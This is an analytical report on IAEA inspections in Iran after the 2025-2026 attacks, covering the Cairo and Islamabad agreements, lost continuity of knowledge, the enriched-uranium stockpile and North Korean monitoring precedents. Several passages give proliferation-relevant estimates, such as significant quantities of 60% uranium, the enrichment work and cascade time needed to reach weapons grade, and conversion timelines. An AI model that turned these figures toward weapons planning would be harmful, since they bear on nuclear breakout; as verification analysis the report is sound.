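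Iran then tried to write this control into an agreement. A draft it sent on 14 August would have required the IAEA to request access to undamaged sites "on a case by case basis" instead of giving the usual notice. Iran would have sent a report on the damaged sites within a month of concluding the arrangement, and the two sides would then have negotiated the next steps. Grossi replied a day later that the IAEA would keep giving notice as before. He was willing to discuss how inspectors would enter damaged plants and to adapt inspections to Iran's security concerns, within the existing agreement.

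Talks in Vienna on 22 August did not settle the matter. Iran still let inspectors into the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 27 and 28 August, so it could admit them when it wanted to without a new agreement.

### The Cairo agreement

The text that Grossi and Araghchi signed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 is not public. In a statement to the Board the next day, Grossi described it as a technical document on how to carry out safeguards (IAEA, 2025). At undamaged sites, the IAEA would continue to give notice of its visits. For the bombed sites, Iran would report "at the earliest possible time" on the buildings and the nuclear material, and the report would make inspections possible. Technical staff from both sides would review the methods for each plant.

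The agreement didn't settle who had the final say over inspectors' entry. Grossi said that it didn't amend the safeguards agreement, under which Iran must admit inspectors. He also said that Iran would follow its "recently adopted internal procedures", which meant approval by the Supreme National Security Council. Both sides could sign because each could interpret the text in its own way, but the question of who decided came up again as soon as the IAEA tried to use the agreement.

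On 10 and 11 September the IAEA gave notice of inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran and seven inspections at undamaged facilities in Isfahan. Iran allowed only the inspections at the Tehran Research Reactor. On 6 October the IAEA complained that Iran had kept inspectors out despite 14 days' notice. Access then improved, and in October and November inspectors made ten visits, three to Bushehr and seven to the four Tehran facilities.

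On 11 November Iran replied to a further complaint, saying that any cooperation depended on the Supreme National Security Council. It said the IAEA had carried out 11 inspections since late August and suggested that a cooperative approach would lead to more. The IAEA's own figures show at least 12, so the two sides evidently counted differently. On 12 November inspectors set off for the undamaged facilities at Isfahan, with Iran's advance agreement.

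According to the IAEA's November report, Iran had begun to provide access to undamaged sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* summarises the report as finding that Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement, which is true only of the bombed sites.

On 20 November the Board adopted a resolution, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, telling Iran to report "without delay" on its enriched uranium and the damaged plants. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day. According to Tehran Times' *One more sign IAEA is a Western tool*, Araghchi argued that the agreement had already lost its basis because Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of UN sanctions resolutions.

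Termination did not end the visits. The IAEA gave these figures for Iran's 22 declared facilities as they stood on 27 February 2026, a day before the new war:

| Facilities | Number | Visited since the June 2025 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant units | 3 | 3 |
| Undamaged facilities in Tehran | 4 | 4 |
| Undamaged facilities in Isfahan | 4 | 4 |
| Karaj waste store | 1 | 1 |
| Karun power plant (in early construction, no nuclear material) | 1 | 0 |
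| Bombed facilities that had held nuclear material | 7 | 0 |
| Khondab research reactor (bombed while under construction) | 1 | 0 |
| New Isfahan enrichment plant | 1 | 0 |

Inspectors had reached 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities and none of the bombed ones. The IAEA could not verify Iran's statement in February that the new Isfahan plant had also been attacked, because it didn't know exactly where the plant was.

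The last two visits of that period give some idea of how Iran decided. In its 2 February letter about continuing threats, Iran told the IAEA that requests to inspect the Karaj waste store and a small location in Tehran were "under consideration". Inspectors were at both places by 15 February. The threats had hardly receded, since the United States and Israel attacked less than two weeks later. But the diplomacy had changed. Grossi met Araghchi in Geneva on 16 February and attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States the next day. Iran may have opened the two sites to improve the atmosphere for those talks, although it gave no such reason.

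### The second halt and the Islamabad memorandum

The IAEA stopped inspections again on 28 February 2026, when the new attacks began, and had no access to any site for three months. Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June, where they carried out the regular quarterly inspection and examined updated design documents for all three units. Grossi said on 8 June that he had occasional contact with Araghchi but that the channel of communication was basically "broken", according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear watchdog calls on Iran to ‘re-engage’*.

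A week later the United States appeared to have solved the problem. Vice-President JD Vance said on 15 June that inspectors would return to Iran under a new memorandum of understanding (Guldogan, 2026, *Vance says nuclear inspectors to return to Iran under peace deal*). Pakistan had mediated the document, known as the Islamabad memorandum, and the two presidents signed it on 17 June. On 22 June, after talks in Switzerland, Vance went further and said that Iran had agreed to invite the inspectors back (South China Morning Post, 2026, *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US*).

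The memorandum, which Vance called a very general document of about a page and a half, committed the two governments to less than that. Its 14 points gave the IAEA the task of supervising the dilution of Iran's highly enriched uranium inside the country, but only under a mechanism that the governments had yet to agree on. They gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a full agreement. The Arms Control Association expected that timetable to be difficult to meet (*Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations*, 2026).

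Outlook India's *Iran Declares Islamabad Agreement in Full Crisis Mode* (2026) reports that talks on the remaining terms would start only once the first measures on security, shipping and money were under way. Between Vance's two announcements, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran did not plan to give inspectors access to nuclear sites until it had finished its talks with Washington, according to the Russian-language news outlet RTVI. Vance was describing what the United States expected from a final agreement, and Iran had not yet accepted inspections as a first step.

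The truce broke down over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz before the 60 days were up. The United States resumed its strikes in early July and its naval blockade later, while Iran attacked US bases and commercial ships. President Trump said Iran had broken the memorandum first and that it "meant nothing". Baghaei answered that Iran would keep its promises only if Washington kept its own, according to Gulf News' *Tehran declares it will halt obligations under MoU as US resumes strikes*. Daily Pakistan's *Iran officially suspends Islamabad MoU, escalating attacks in Gulf* reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi announced later in July that Iran had suspended all its commitments.

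No inspection took place under the memorandum. In September, Farrey told the Board on behalf of the four Western powers that the IAEA had not had access to any declared facility since June. The only visit in June, to Bushehr, took place two weeks before the two presidents signed the memorandum.

In August, Iran added a new condition. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not inspect the damaged sites until a protocol for inspections under wartime conditions was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Such a protocol resembles what Grossi had offered to discuss a year earlier, and what the two sides had partly written down in Cairo before Iran cancelled that agreement.

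Bushehr remained the exception, and inspectors went there again from 12 to 15 September, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The visit came days after a Board meeting at which the Western powers had proposed reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. The article calls it the IAEA's only visit since June 2025, but the IAEA's own reports disprove that; it was the only visit of that quarter. Iran has less to hide or protect at Bushehr than elsewhere, since the plant runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and has no enrichment equipment.

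Iran's position hardened in November. In a letter to the IAEA early that month, it ruled out inspections until others had dealt with "the root causes of the present situation". On 15 November Gharibabadi said on television that Iran would not open the damaged facilities until its conditions were met and the war had "permanently ended", according to The Straits Times' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*. He suspected that the request for access was meant to show how well American weapons had worked. Less than a week earlier, Baghaei had insisted that Iran was still meeting its obligations to the IAEA, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

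### Refusal, danger and rubble

Iran's refusal, danger to inspectors and physical blockage have all kept the IAEA out at different times, and each has a different remedy. Iran's government can reverse a refusal, danger from air strikes recedes when the strikes stop, and a blocked tunnel must be dug out.

The IAEA itself halted inspections on 13 June 2025 and 28 February 2026, because inspectors could not work safely while aircraft were bombing nuclear sites. By September 2025, the first attacks had been over for more than two months, the facilities at Isfahan that the IAEA wanted to see were undamaged, and inspectors had just worked safely at Bushehr, but Iran still refused to let them into Isfahan.

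Iran's handling of the new enrichment plant is even clearer evidence of refusal. In February 2026 the IAEA asked to examine the plant's design documents and offered to do so at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Rubble or danger at the plant would not have prevented that meeting, and Iran was admitting inspectors elsewhere that month. The IAEA had still not seen the documents when the war resumed.

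The two sides disagree most sharply about the bombed plants, where the reasons for inspectors' absence overlap. On 19 November 2026 the four Western powers repeated to the Board their claim that no technical reason kept the IAEA out, and said that inspectors had long been ready to go (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran replied that the US and Israeli attacks had caused the standoff (The Times of Israel, 2026, *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*). Najafi, who had pleaded impossibility in September, had also complained that the Western governments did not seriously address inspectors' safety.

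The Western claim concerns technical obstacles and leaves out the risk of another air raid. That risk was not remote in November, when the United States was still at war with Iran. The United States could remove much of the danger by promising not to strike while inspectors were at work. Tehran Times complained in 2025 that the Board's resolution contained no such assurance.

Still, danger doesn't explain all of Iran's conduct. Both sides accepted the risk at Bushehr twice in 2026, despite that spring's attacks on the site. Iran's conditions also may not be limited to safety. In its talks with Washington, it wants the release of frozen assets and an end to sanctions. If Gharibabadi meant those demands too, inspectors could remain shut out even after the strikes end.

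There is rubble at the bombed sites, but it is difficult to say how much it blocks. Araghchi said in June 2026 that the enriched uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no immediate plans to retrieve it, as Guldogan reported. Diplomats believed that much of it was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where bombs had hit the entrances but done limited damage, according to Israel National News' *IAEA: Iran blocking inspections of bombed nuclear sites*. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the complex. The traffic shows that people could reach the entrance, though not that they could get inside. If Iran let them, inspectors could go that far and see what was blocked. To measure the uranium, they would need a way into the tunnels, which might first take months of digging.

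## Continuity of knowledge and what is lost when monitoring stops

Inspectors visit a plant for a few days at a time. Between visits, the IAEA relies on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of the nuclear material from one visit to the next. As long as the record is intact, inspectors don't have to reweigh a sealed cylinder of uranium. If the record breaks, they have to measure the material again, and later measurements can't recover some of the missing information.

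### How the record is built

Enrichment plants work with uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas when heated, and store it in steel cylinders. An inspector weighs a full cylinder, takes a sample, notes the cylinder's number and fixes a seal across the valve. One common seal is a small metal cap with random scratches on its inner surface. The IAEA photographs the scratches beforehand and checks them against the photographs when inspectors bring the seal back to Vienna. Electronic seals send light through a loop of fibre and log the time whenever someone opens the loop.

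Cameras photograph the cylinder storage area at intervals shorter than the time needed to move a cylinder, so a removal should appear in at least one frame.

In an enrichment plant, an online monitor measures the enrichment of the uranium gas flowing through the pipes, which a camera can't show. A detector on the pipe counts gamma rays from U-235, while pressure and temperature readings give the total amount of uranium gas passing through, and the two together give the enrichment. Reactors that refuel while running pose a similar problem, because inspectors cannot reach the fuel until it arrives in the cooling pond. Whitlock, in the *Brazilian Journal of Radiation Sciences*, describes how monitors in Canadian-designed reactors detect fuel leaving the core and count the bundles.

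The plant's own operating records connect these readings. If the logs show 10 kg of new uranium enriched to 60%, it contains 6 kg of U-235, all of which came from the feed. If the feed was enriched to 5%, the plant used at least 120 kg of it, and the feed cylinders should be at least that much lighter. To hide some of the product, an operator would have to falsify the weights, the logs and the monitor readings so that they still agreed.

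### When one device fails, and when all do

Monitoring devices also fail in peacetime. If a camera in a storage area stops for a week, inspectors check the seals, count the cylinders, compare the records and perhaps reweigh a few items. If everything agrees, they have lost very little knowledge. A broken data link, like those at Ukrainian plants in 2022, need not leave a gap in the record if the camera keeps storing its pictures. At sensitive storage areas, the IAEA uses two devices that work on different principles, so that no single fault or trick can defeat both.

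War can defeat overlapping safeguards because it can disable them all at once. An air raid can cut power to the cameras, tear seals off cylinders, burn the plant's logs and force inspectors to leave. Afterwards, the IAEA has no independent evidence to check the state's account against.

The gap in the IAEA's monitoring of Iran was partial before it became total. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and monitors the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, including the online enrichment monitor at Natanz, its main enrichment site. Inspectors could still account for the uranium because they kept visiting the enrichment plants to weigh and sample it. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), they were at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. The bombing began two days later, and by September the IAEA had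 lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium as well.

The findings of even a successful visit go out of date if no monitoring follows. In February 2026 the IAEA could still confirm that, as of late December, nobody was reprocessing nuclear fuel (separating plutonium from it chemically) at the Tehran Research Reactor. By June it could no longer confirm this, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

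### The uranium Iran had

The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is 9,874.9 kg as of 13 June 2025, excluding the weight of the fluorine. The U-235 figures below are calculated using the upper enrichment limit of each band. Uranium at 20% counts as HEU, so the table divides the U-235 in the 20% and 60% bands by 25 kg, and in the 2% and 5% bands by 75 kg.

| Material | Uranium | U-235, at most | Significant quantities, at most |
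|---|---|---|---|
| Hexafluoride, up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| Hexafluoride, up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Hexafluoride, up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| Hexafluoride, up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |
| Other forms, such as fuel | 834.4 kg | not calculated | not calculated |

The 60% material is less than a twentieth of the total weight, but it matters most. Its 440.9 kg of uranium contains 264.5 kg of U-235. Dividing that by 25 kg per bomb gives 10.6, which is why the material is usually described as "enough for about ten bombs".

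That phrase needs care because making weapons-grade uranium would require enriching the material further, which would leave some U-235 in the waste stream. If the waste left the plant at 20% enrichment, each significant quantity at 90% would take about 49 kg of the 60% material, and the whole stock would yield nine significant quantities. Grossi has also pointed out that having enough material for up to ten bombs does not mean that Iran has a bomb, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

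Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The other 8.0 kg is an estimate based on Iran's declarations and the plants' past operation. The stock had grown by 32.3 kg in the four weeks before the attack, so the unverified part is about a week's production. It contains 4.8 kg of U-235, a fifth of a significant quantity. The total was therefore a good estimate for the day the bombing started, but the IAEA cannot say how much of the uranium is left or where it is.

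Iran may have moved some of its stockpile of nuclear material. On the first day of the bombing, Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of material out of a safeguarded plant. A year later he spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still at Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, but no inspector had been able to check.

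The IAEA's detection goal for material like Iran's 60% enriched uranium is one month, but by early December 2026 the agency had not seen that uranium for more than 17 months. Iran would probably need longer than the one to three weeks that the IAEA allows for turning a pure uranium compound into weapon parts, because the attacks damaged the area at Isfahan where Iran could make uranium metal. Still, 17 months would leave time for a good deal of repair work.

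### What inspectors can measure again

Uranium lasts, so if the cylinders are intact in a tunnel, inspectors can weigh and sample them whenever they reach them, as accurately as in 2025. The cylinders in a stockpile of this kind are about a metre long and 12 cm across, and Iran's 60% uranium would fit into 16 or more of them, according to Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* That is few enough for inspectors to measure every one instead of taking a sample. But cylinders this small are also easy to move. If there were 16, all equally full, each would hold about 16.5 kg of U-235, and any two would contain more than a significant quantity.

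Burst cylinders would be much harder to account for. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air, giving off toxic hydrogen fluoride and leaving the uranium as dust and crust on nearby surfaces. Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, thinks Iran may itself be struggling to recover dispersed material.

The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2% when an enrichment plant closes its material balance. For Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium, this would be about half a kilogram of U-235. The expected error for waste in separate storage is 25%, and contaminated rubble is at least as difficult to measure as ordinary waste. At 25%, the error would be 6 or 7 kg if a tenth of the stock were in rubble. If half were in rubble, the error would be about 33 kg, more than a significant quantity, which is the IAEA's measure of enough material for a bomb. If Iran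 reported that a tenth of the stock had scattered beyond recovery, inspectors would have to decide whether to believe a claim covering about 26 kg of U-235, also more than a significant quantity.

### The centrifuges nobody counted

The IAEA needs to know how many centrifuges Iran has made, as well as how many inspectors can find. Under the 2015 deal, the agency monitored the equipment that produced rotors (the spinning tubes inside a centrifuge) and bellows (the flexible joints between sections of tube). No centrifuge works without a rotor, so the number of rotors limited how many working centrifuges Iran could have.

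Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and removed the cameras in June 2022. In 2025 the IAEA told its Board that it would never be able to restore continuity of knowledge of centrifuges, rotors and bellows. It also gave up on restoring its records of heavy water and of uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment.

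A new count would not close this gap. Before the bombing, inspectors knew of more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at three plants, in 125 linked groups called cascades, but they did not know how many others Iran had made and stored. The bombing made the problem worse by also hitting workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan. Suppose Iran's records list 500 rotors at Karaj and inspectors find the remains of 300. The other 200 could be in fragments under the ruins or in a warehouse. Workshop logs and purchase records for carbon fibre and special steel could help set an upper limit, but they would not give a count.

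Even a small error in the centrifuge count would matter. An earlier arrangement at Fordow used up to 870 IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced model, in five cascades, or 174 per cascade. Outside analysts commonly credit an IR-6 with about five separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, per year. Enriching enough 60% uranium to 90% for one significant quantity takes about 62 units if the waste leaves at 20%. Once running, a single cascade could do that in about 26 days, and its 174 machines are less than 1% of the number Iran had installed.

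### North Korea's fuel rods

North Korea destroyed evidence of another kind in 1994, while inspectors watched.

In May 1992 North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all in 1990. Inspectors took samples at Yongbyon, the country's nuclear centre. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples gave several dates instead of one. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same operation. North Korea had evidently separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but the IAEA couldn't tell whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or several kilograms.

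The core of the small reactor at Yongbyon held about 8,000 fuel rods. North Korea said that nearly all of them had been there since the reactor started up in 1986. The IAEA suspected that North Korea had replaced many of them during a long shutdown in 1989 and extracted plutonium from the old ones. Inspectors hoped to find the answer in the core, because replacement rods would have spent less time in the reactor and would contain fewer fission products.

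The IAEA therefore wanted to set aside about 300 rods from chosen positions and measure them. It needed to know the positions because fuel near the middle of a core burns faster than fuel at the edge. A lightly burned rod would point to a replacement if it came from the middle, but might be normal if it came from the edge.

In May 1994 North Korea began to unload its Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors select any fuel rods. Inspectors watched the fuel go into the cooling pond, so they could keep track of the rods. But workers mixed the rods, and nobody could tell afterwards where each one had been in the reactor. In early June, Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, told the Security Council that the agency could no longer establish whether North Korea had diverted plutonium from the reactor in the past. US intelligence estimated that North Korea had enough plutonium for one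 or possibly two weapons, which inspectors could neither confirm nor rule out.

Scientists have since developed a method that might recover part of the answer. The graphite blocks in such a reactor contain traces of boron and other elements, whose isotopes change as neutrons strike them. By measuring these isotopes in graphite samples, analysts can estimate to within a few per cent how much plutonium the reactor has ever made. But North Korea would have to let someone drill into the reactor. The reactor has also run for years since 1994, so analysts would have to subtract the plutonium it made in that time.

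### Rebuilding a baseline in Iran

Iran could lose similar evidence even if all its uranium stayed in the country. If workers emptied several cylinders into one tank, inspectors could still measure the total but could no longer match the contents to the cylinders they sealed in 2025. The dilution foreseen in the Islamabad memorandum carries the same risk, so inspectors would have to measure the uranium first.

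Rebuilding inspectors' knowledge starts with the special report that Iran still has to submit, which would have to cover every batch of uranium and every bombed plant. Even a false report would be useful, because it would commit Iran to figures that inspectors could check.

Grossi said in June 2026 that inspectors on the first visit would check whether the IAEA's seals were intact and whether any material was missing, according to The Jerusalem Post. If a seal were intact, much of what the IAEA knew about the cylinder before monitoring stopped would still hold, though inspectors would probably still reweigh it. A broken seal would prove little, since an explosion or a recovery crew could have broken it. Inspectors could compare their findings with the IAEA's count of tagged cylinders from May and June 2025, which Rauf notes is accurate and lists them by quantity and enrichment.

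Inspectors would then weigh the cylinders, measure the radiation through the walls and send samples to a laboratory. They would also have to check the low-enriched uranium. Making one significant quantity at 60% takes at least 500 kg of uranium at 5%, so secret enrichment since June 2025 would have left a shortfall in that stock, unless Iran had used undeclared uranium.

Operating logs and interviews with staff could help explain any discrepancy. Interviews would be delicate because Iran's safeguards agreement gives inspectors no express right to question workers, and because the United States offered a $20 million reward in November 2026 for information about the nuclear programme. Iran said the offer could turn inspectors into spies, and Grossi promised to try to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

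The IAEA has reconstructed an account of nuclear material from old records before. South Africa, which had secretly made highly enriched uranium for bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 after dismantling the bombs. Inspectors used years of operating data from its enrichment plant to calculate how much it should have produced, and compared that with what they measured. They found no sign that South Africa was hiding material, but some uncertainty remained, even though the government cooperated and the plant had not been bombed.

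For Iran, Rauf proposes that IAEA specialists in safeguards, security and safety help the country's atomic energy organisation recover the material, sort it by composition and enrichment, and reconstruct the material balance areas. This would let inspectors see the uranium as it came out of the rubble, before anyone could rearrange it, but the IAEA would then have to audit an account it had helped write. It would also need the access that Iran has so far refused.

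Grossi's offer of November 2026 was more modest. He proposed technical talks about future inspections and asked Iran for a report on the sites that had not been attacked. Iran rejected the proposal, according to news.at's *Iran lehnt Vorschlag für Gespräche zu Atominspektionen ab*. The report would not have shown where the uranium enriched to 60% was, but it would also have revealed little of use in planning airstrikes.

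Even a complete count of the 2025 stock would leave older gaps unresolved. Inspectors believe Iran may have moved nuclear material, possibly including full cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, from undeclared sites to an unknown location in 2003 and 2004. No one can check this against the 2025 inventory because the inventory never included that material.

### "Not able to conclude"

Grossi wrote in November 2026 that the IAEA was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", The Business Times reported. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, correctly told its readers that the report did not by itself prove diversion. Without access, the IAEA would have had to write the same sentence whether Iran had made the uranium into bomb parts or left it untouched in a tunnel.

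Iran's refusal to admit inspectors could be weak evidence that it has diverted uranium, since a government that had done so would have more reason to refuse. But a government that feared another air raid might refuse as well. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that Iran has diverted material, and that there is a 90% chance it would keep inspectors out if it had and a 70% chance if it had not. The refusal should then raise the observer's estimate of diversion from 10% to only 12.5%.

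Monthly inspections deter a government from diverting uranium largely because it has to expect discovery within weeks. Iran has not faced that risk at its bombed plants since June 2025. Other governments have to plan without knowing where the uranium is, and some may act on worst-case assumptions. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 without any finding that Iran had diverted the stockpile.

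Inspectors could still remove much of the doubt, at least about the uranium. If they find every cylinder of uranium enriched to 60% sealed and full, they can conclude that nobody used it during the gap in monitoring. If any are missing, Iran will have to show that bombs destroyed them, which will get harder as crews clear the rubble.

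## Watching from outside after inspectors are expelled

When inspectors cannot enter a country, the IAEA watches its nuclear sites from outside, mostly through commercial satellite images. North Korea is the longest-running case. Inspectors have not been there since April 2009, and the country has tested five nuclear weapons in that time. The IAEA can usually tell whether a North Korean reactor is running. Outsiders have been much worse at finding enrichment plants, and they can only guess at how much uranium and plutonium the country has.

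### Two expulsions

From November 1994 the IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously to monitor a freeze on five facilities under the Agreed Framework, a deal between North Korea and the United States. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. In December, North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras from every nuclear facility in the country, and warned that it might otherwise remove them itself. The IAEA (2002) told its Board that Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, had replied on 12 December that this would breach the safeguards agreement, and had proposed a meeting of technical experts.

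North Korean officials disabled the equipment, covering the cameras and turning them to the wall. About a hundred officials and staff watched the dismantling at Yongbyon. The inspectors recovered the recordings from all 15 cameras, according to the IAEA. By 27 December the IAEA had a letter telling it to remove its inspectors, according to PBS's *Orders U.N. Nuclear Inspectors to Leave* (2002). Officials at Yongbyon then told the inspectors in person to leave immediately, and the IAEA arranged their departure for 31 December (IAEA, 2002).

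The inspectors had been guarding the spent fuel that North Korea unloaded from its reactor in 1994. After they left, North Korea extracted the plutonium. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, saw a sample of the metal in January 2004. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), he writes that North Korea later used plutonium from this fuel in a nuclear test.

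Inspectors returned in July 2007 to verify a new shutdown, agreed in talks among six countries. In April 2009 the UN condemned North Korea for launching a long-range rocket, and North Korea quit the talks. On 14 April it expelled the inspectors for the second time, telling them to leave as soon as possible. The next day they removed all the IAEA's seals and switched off its cameras, and on 16 April they left, according to the IAEA (2009). A diplomat quoted in International Business Times' *U.N. monitors exit plutonium site on N.Korea's demand* called the expulsion essentially a replay of 2002.

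In November 2010 an official at Yongbyon told Hecker that workers had since finished unloading the reactor, again reprocessed its fuel and delivered the product to the military.

### Water, ice and steam

The IAEA's annual report on North Korea, *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), shows how much the agency can infer from small physical signs. To tell whether the old Yongbyon reactor, which makes plutonium for weapons, is running, the agency watches for cooling water flowing out. Between August 2023 and August 2024 it noticed eleven shutdowns of a few days each and one of up to 26 days, a pattern that matched earlier operating cycles.

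A newer light-water reactor stands beside it. Water began to flow from its cooling system in mid-October 2023, but this didn't prove the reactor was running, since pumps can push water through one that is shut down. When the weather turned cold in December, images showed steam over the outflow and melting ice in the river, which meant the water was warm. The IAEA concluded that the reactor had reached criticality, meaning it was sustaining a chain reaction.

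Reprocessing is harder to follow because it happens inside a closed building, so the IAEA watches a nearby plant that supplies the building with steam. The steam plant ran on and off for about two months in mid-2023, which the IAEA considered consistent with waste treatment or maintenance. In June 2025 Grossi said reprocessing had "likely resumed", according to UN News (2025). He later dated the laboratory's operation to between January and September 2025, as India Strategic (2026) reported. The IAEA's August 2026 report described signs that North Korea had completed the work, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026).

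The IAEA words these reports carefully. It "observes" visible things such as a new roof or a flow of water. It finds "indications" that a plant is operating, and it calls a sign "consistent with" an activity when other explanations remain possible. It attaches no probabilities to these terms. In the 2024 report, the IAEA also warns that without access it cannot confirm whether any facility is operating or what it is for.

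Grossi is sometimes less careful when he speaks. In March 2026 he told the Board that the old reactor "likely continues to operate". In Seoul the next month he said the IAEA had "been able to confirm" a rapid increase in its operations, according to Newswav's *North Korea showing 'serious increase' in ability to make nuclear weapons*. No inspector had entered the country between the two statements, so "likely" was more accurate.

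### State media and foreign intelligence

The IAEA also examines what North Korea publishes. Its 2024 report quotes the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, calling for an exponential increase in nuclear weapons production. Speeches like this are weak evidence of output, because a government that wants to deter its enemies has reason to exaggerate. Official photographs are more useful because analysts can compare a hall's shape, columns and doors with satellite images of a particular building, and a government would find it hard to fake all these details consistently.

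Foreign intelligence services supply some information. In the early 1990s the United States gave the IAEA satellite photographs of sites that North Korea said did not exist. *North Korean Nuclear Weapons Programs*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that North Korea called the pictures fake. The IAEA had good reason to take them seriously because its own plutonium samples already contradicted North Korea's declaration. Without such independent support, intelligence from a government hostile to the inspected state is better treated as a reason to ask for a visit than as a finding. The government supplying it chooses which pictures to share and may refuse to explain how it got them.

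Commercial images avoid part of this problem because anyone, including the accused state, can buy the same picture and dispute the interpretation. The IAEA still relies partly on its member states, however, because voluntary contributions from several of them pay for its images of North Korea.

### The hall nobody found

On 12 November 2010 North Korea took Hecker and two Stanford colleagues, John Lewis and Robert Carlin, to Yongbyon. They saw the pit for the light-water reactor. It measured about 40 by 50 metres, and analysts had already found it in satellite images. Their hosts then led them into a building at the fuel fabrication plant, where they looked down on two halls full of centrifuges. The chief process engineer said there were 2,000, in six cascades. Hecker had expected a "couple of dozen", according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*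 (2010).

He had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was a workshop for metal fuel rods. His hosts said that work on the enrichment plant had begun in April 2009, the month the inspectors left, and had ended a few days before his visit. Satellites could photograph the building's new blue roof, but not what was inside, even though it was in the middle of the country's most closely watched nuclear site.

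Outsiders found the reactor but missed the centrifuges partly because the reactor would release far more heat. It was designed to produce 100 megawatts of heat, of which Hecker estimated that 25 to 30 megawatts would become electricity, leaving at least 70 megawatts to go into the river or the air. The enrichment hall had a claimed capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year. Even at 100 kilowatt-hours per unit, about twice what modern plants use, its centrifuges would draw only about 90 kilowatts on average. Centrifuges are also compact, and North Korea fitted 2,000 of them into 1,200 to 1,500 square metres of floor.

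Hecker could not verify during the visit that the centrifuges were running, and his hosts hurried him past the control room screens. He calculated that the plant could make up to 2 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year for the new reactor or, with the cascades rearranged, up to 40 kg of HEU for weapons. He noted that inspectors or instruments on site could easily show which it was making. He worried most that a second plant, as large or larger, might exist somewhere else.

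Outside observers have done better since then. The IAEA has for years watched a compound at Kangson, near Pyongyang, whose layout resembles that of the Yongbyon plant. It saw construction of an annex begin there in February 2024, and the exterior was complete by early April. There were indications that the annex started operating in January 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*.

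The IAEA also used satellite imagery to spot a new building under construction at Yongbyon between December 2024 and May 2025. At that stage it said only that the building resembled Kangson, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*. In June 2026 state media published photographs of Kim's visit to an enrichment plant with cascades on two floors. The IAEA matched the photographs to the building and identified it as the second enrichment plant at Yongbyon (ExchangeMonitor, 2026). It therefore used evidence released by North Korea to confirm what it had suspected from the satellite imagery.

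| Enrichment site | How outsiders learned what was inside | Cascades |
|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon, first plant | North Korea showed it to Hecker's delegation in 2010 | 6 in 2010, reportedly 12 by 2026 |
| Kangson | The IAEA noticed its resemblance to the first Yongbyon plant | About 24, an estimate |
| Yongbyon, second plant | The IAEA matched North Korean photographs to a building it had watched since 2025 | Room for up to 28 |

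### From buildings to bomb material

The number of cascades alone does not show how much uranium the plant can enrich. If each of the 28 cascades in the new building performs like one of the six that Hecker saw, together they would have a capacity of about 37,000 separative work units a year, enough for roughly 190 kg of HEU by Hecker's ratio. The figure would be 95 kg if half of the cascades were idle, or 380 kg if all of them ran and each machine had twice the capacity. The IAEA could not confirm the number of centrifuges in each cascade, their performance or how much they run, Financial News reported, so it has no basis for choosing among these figures.

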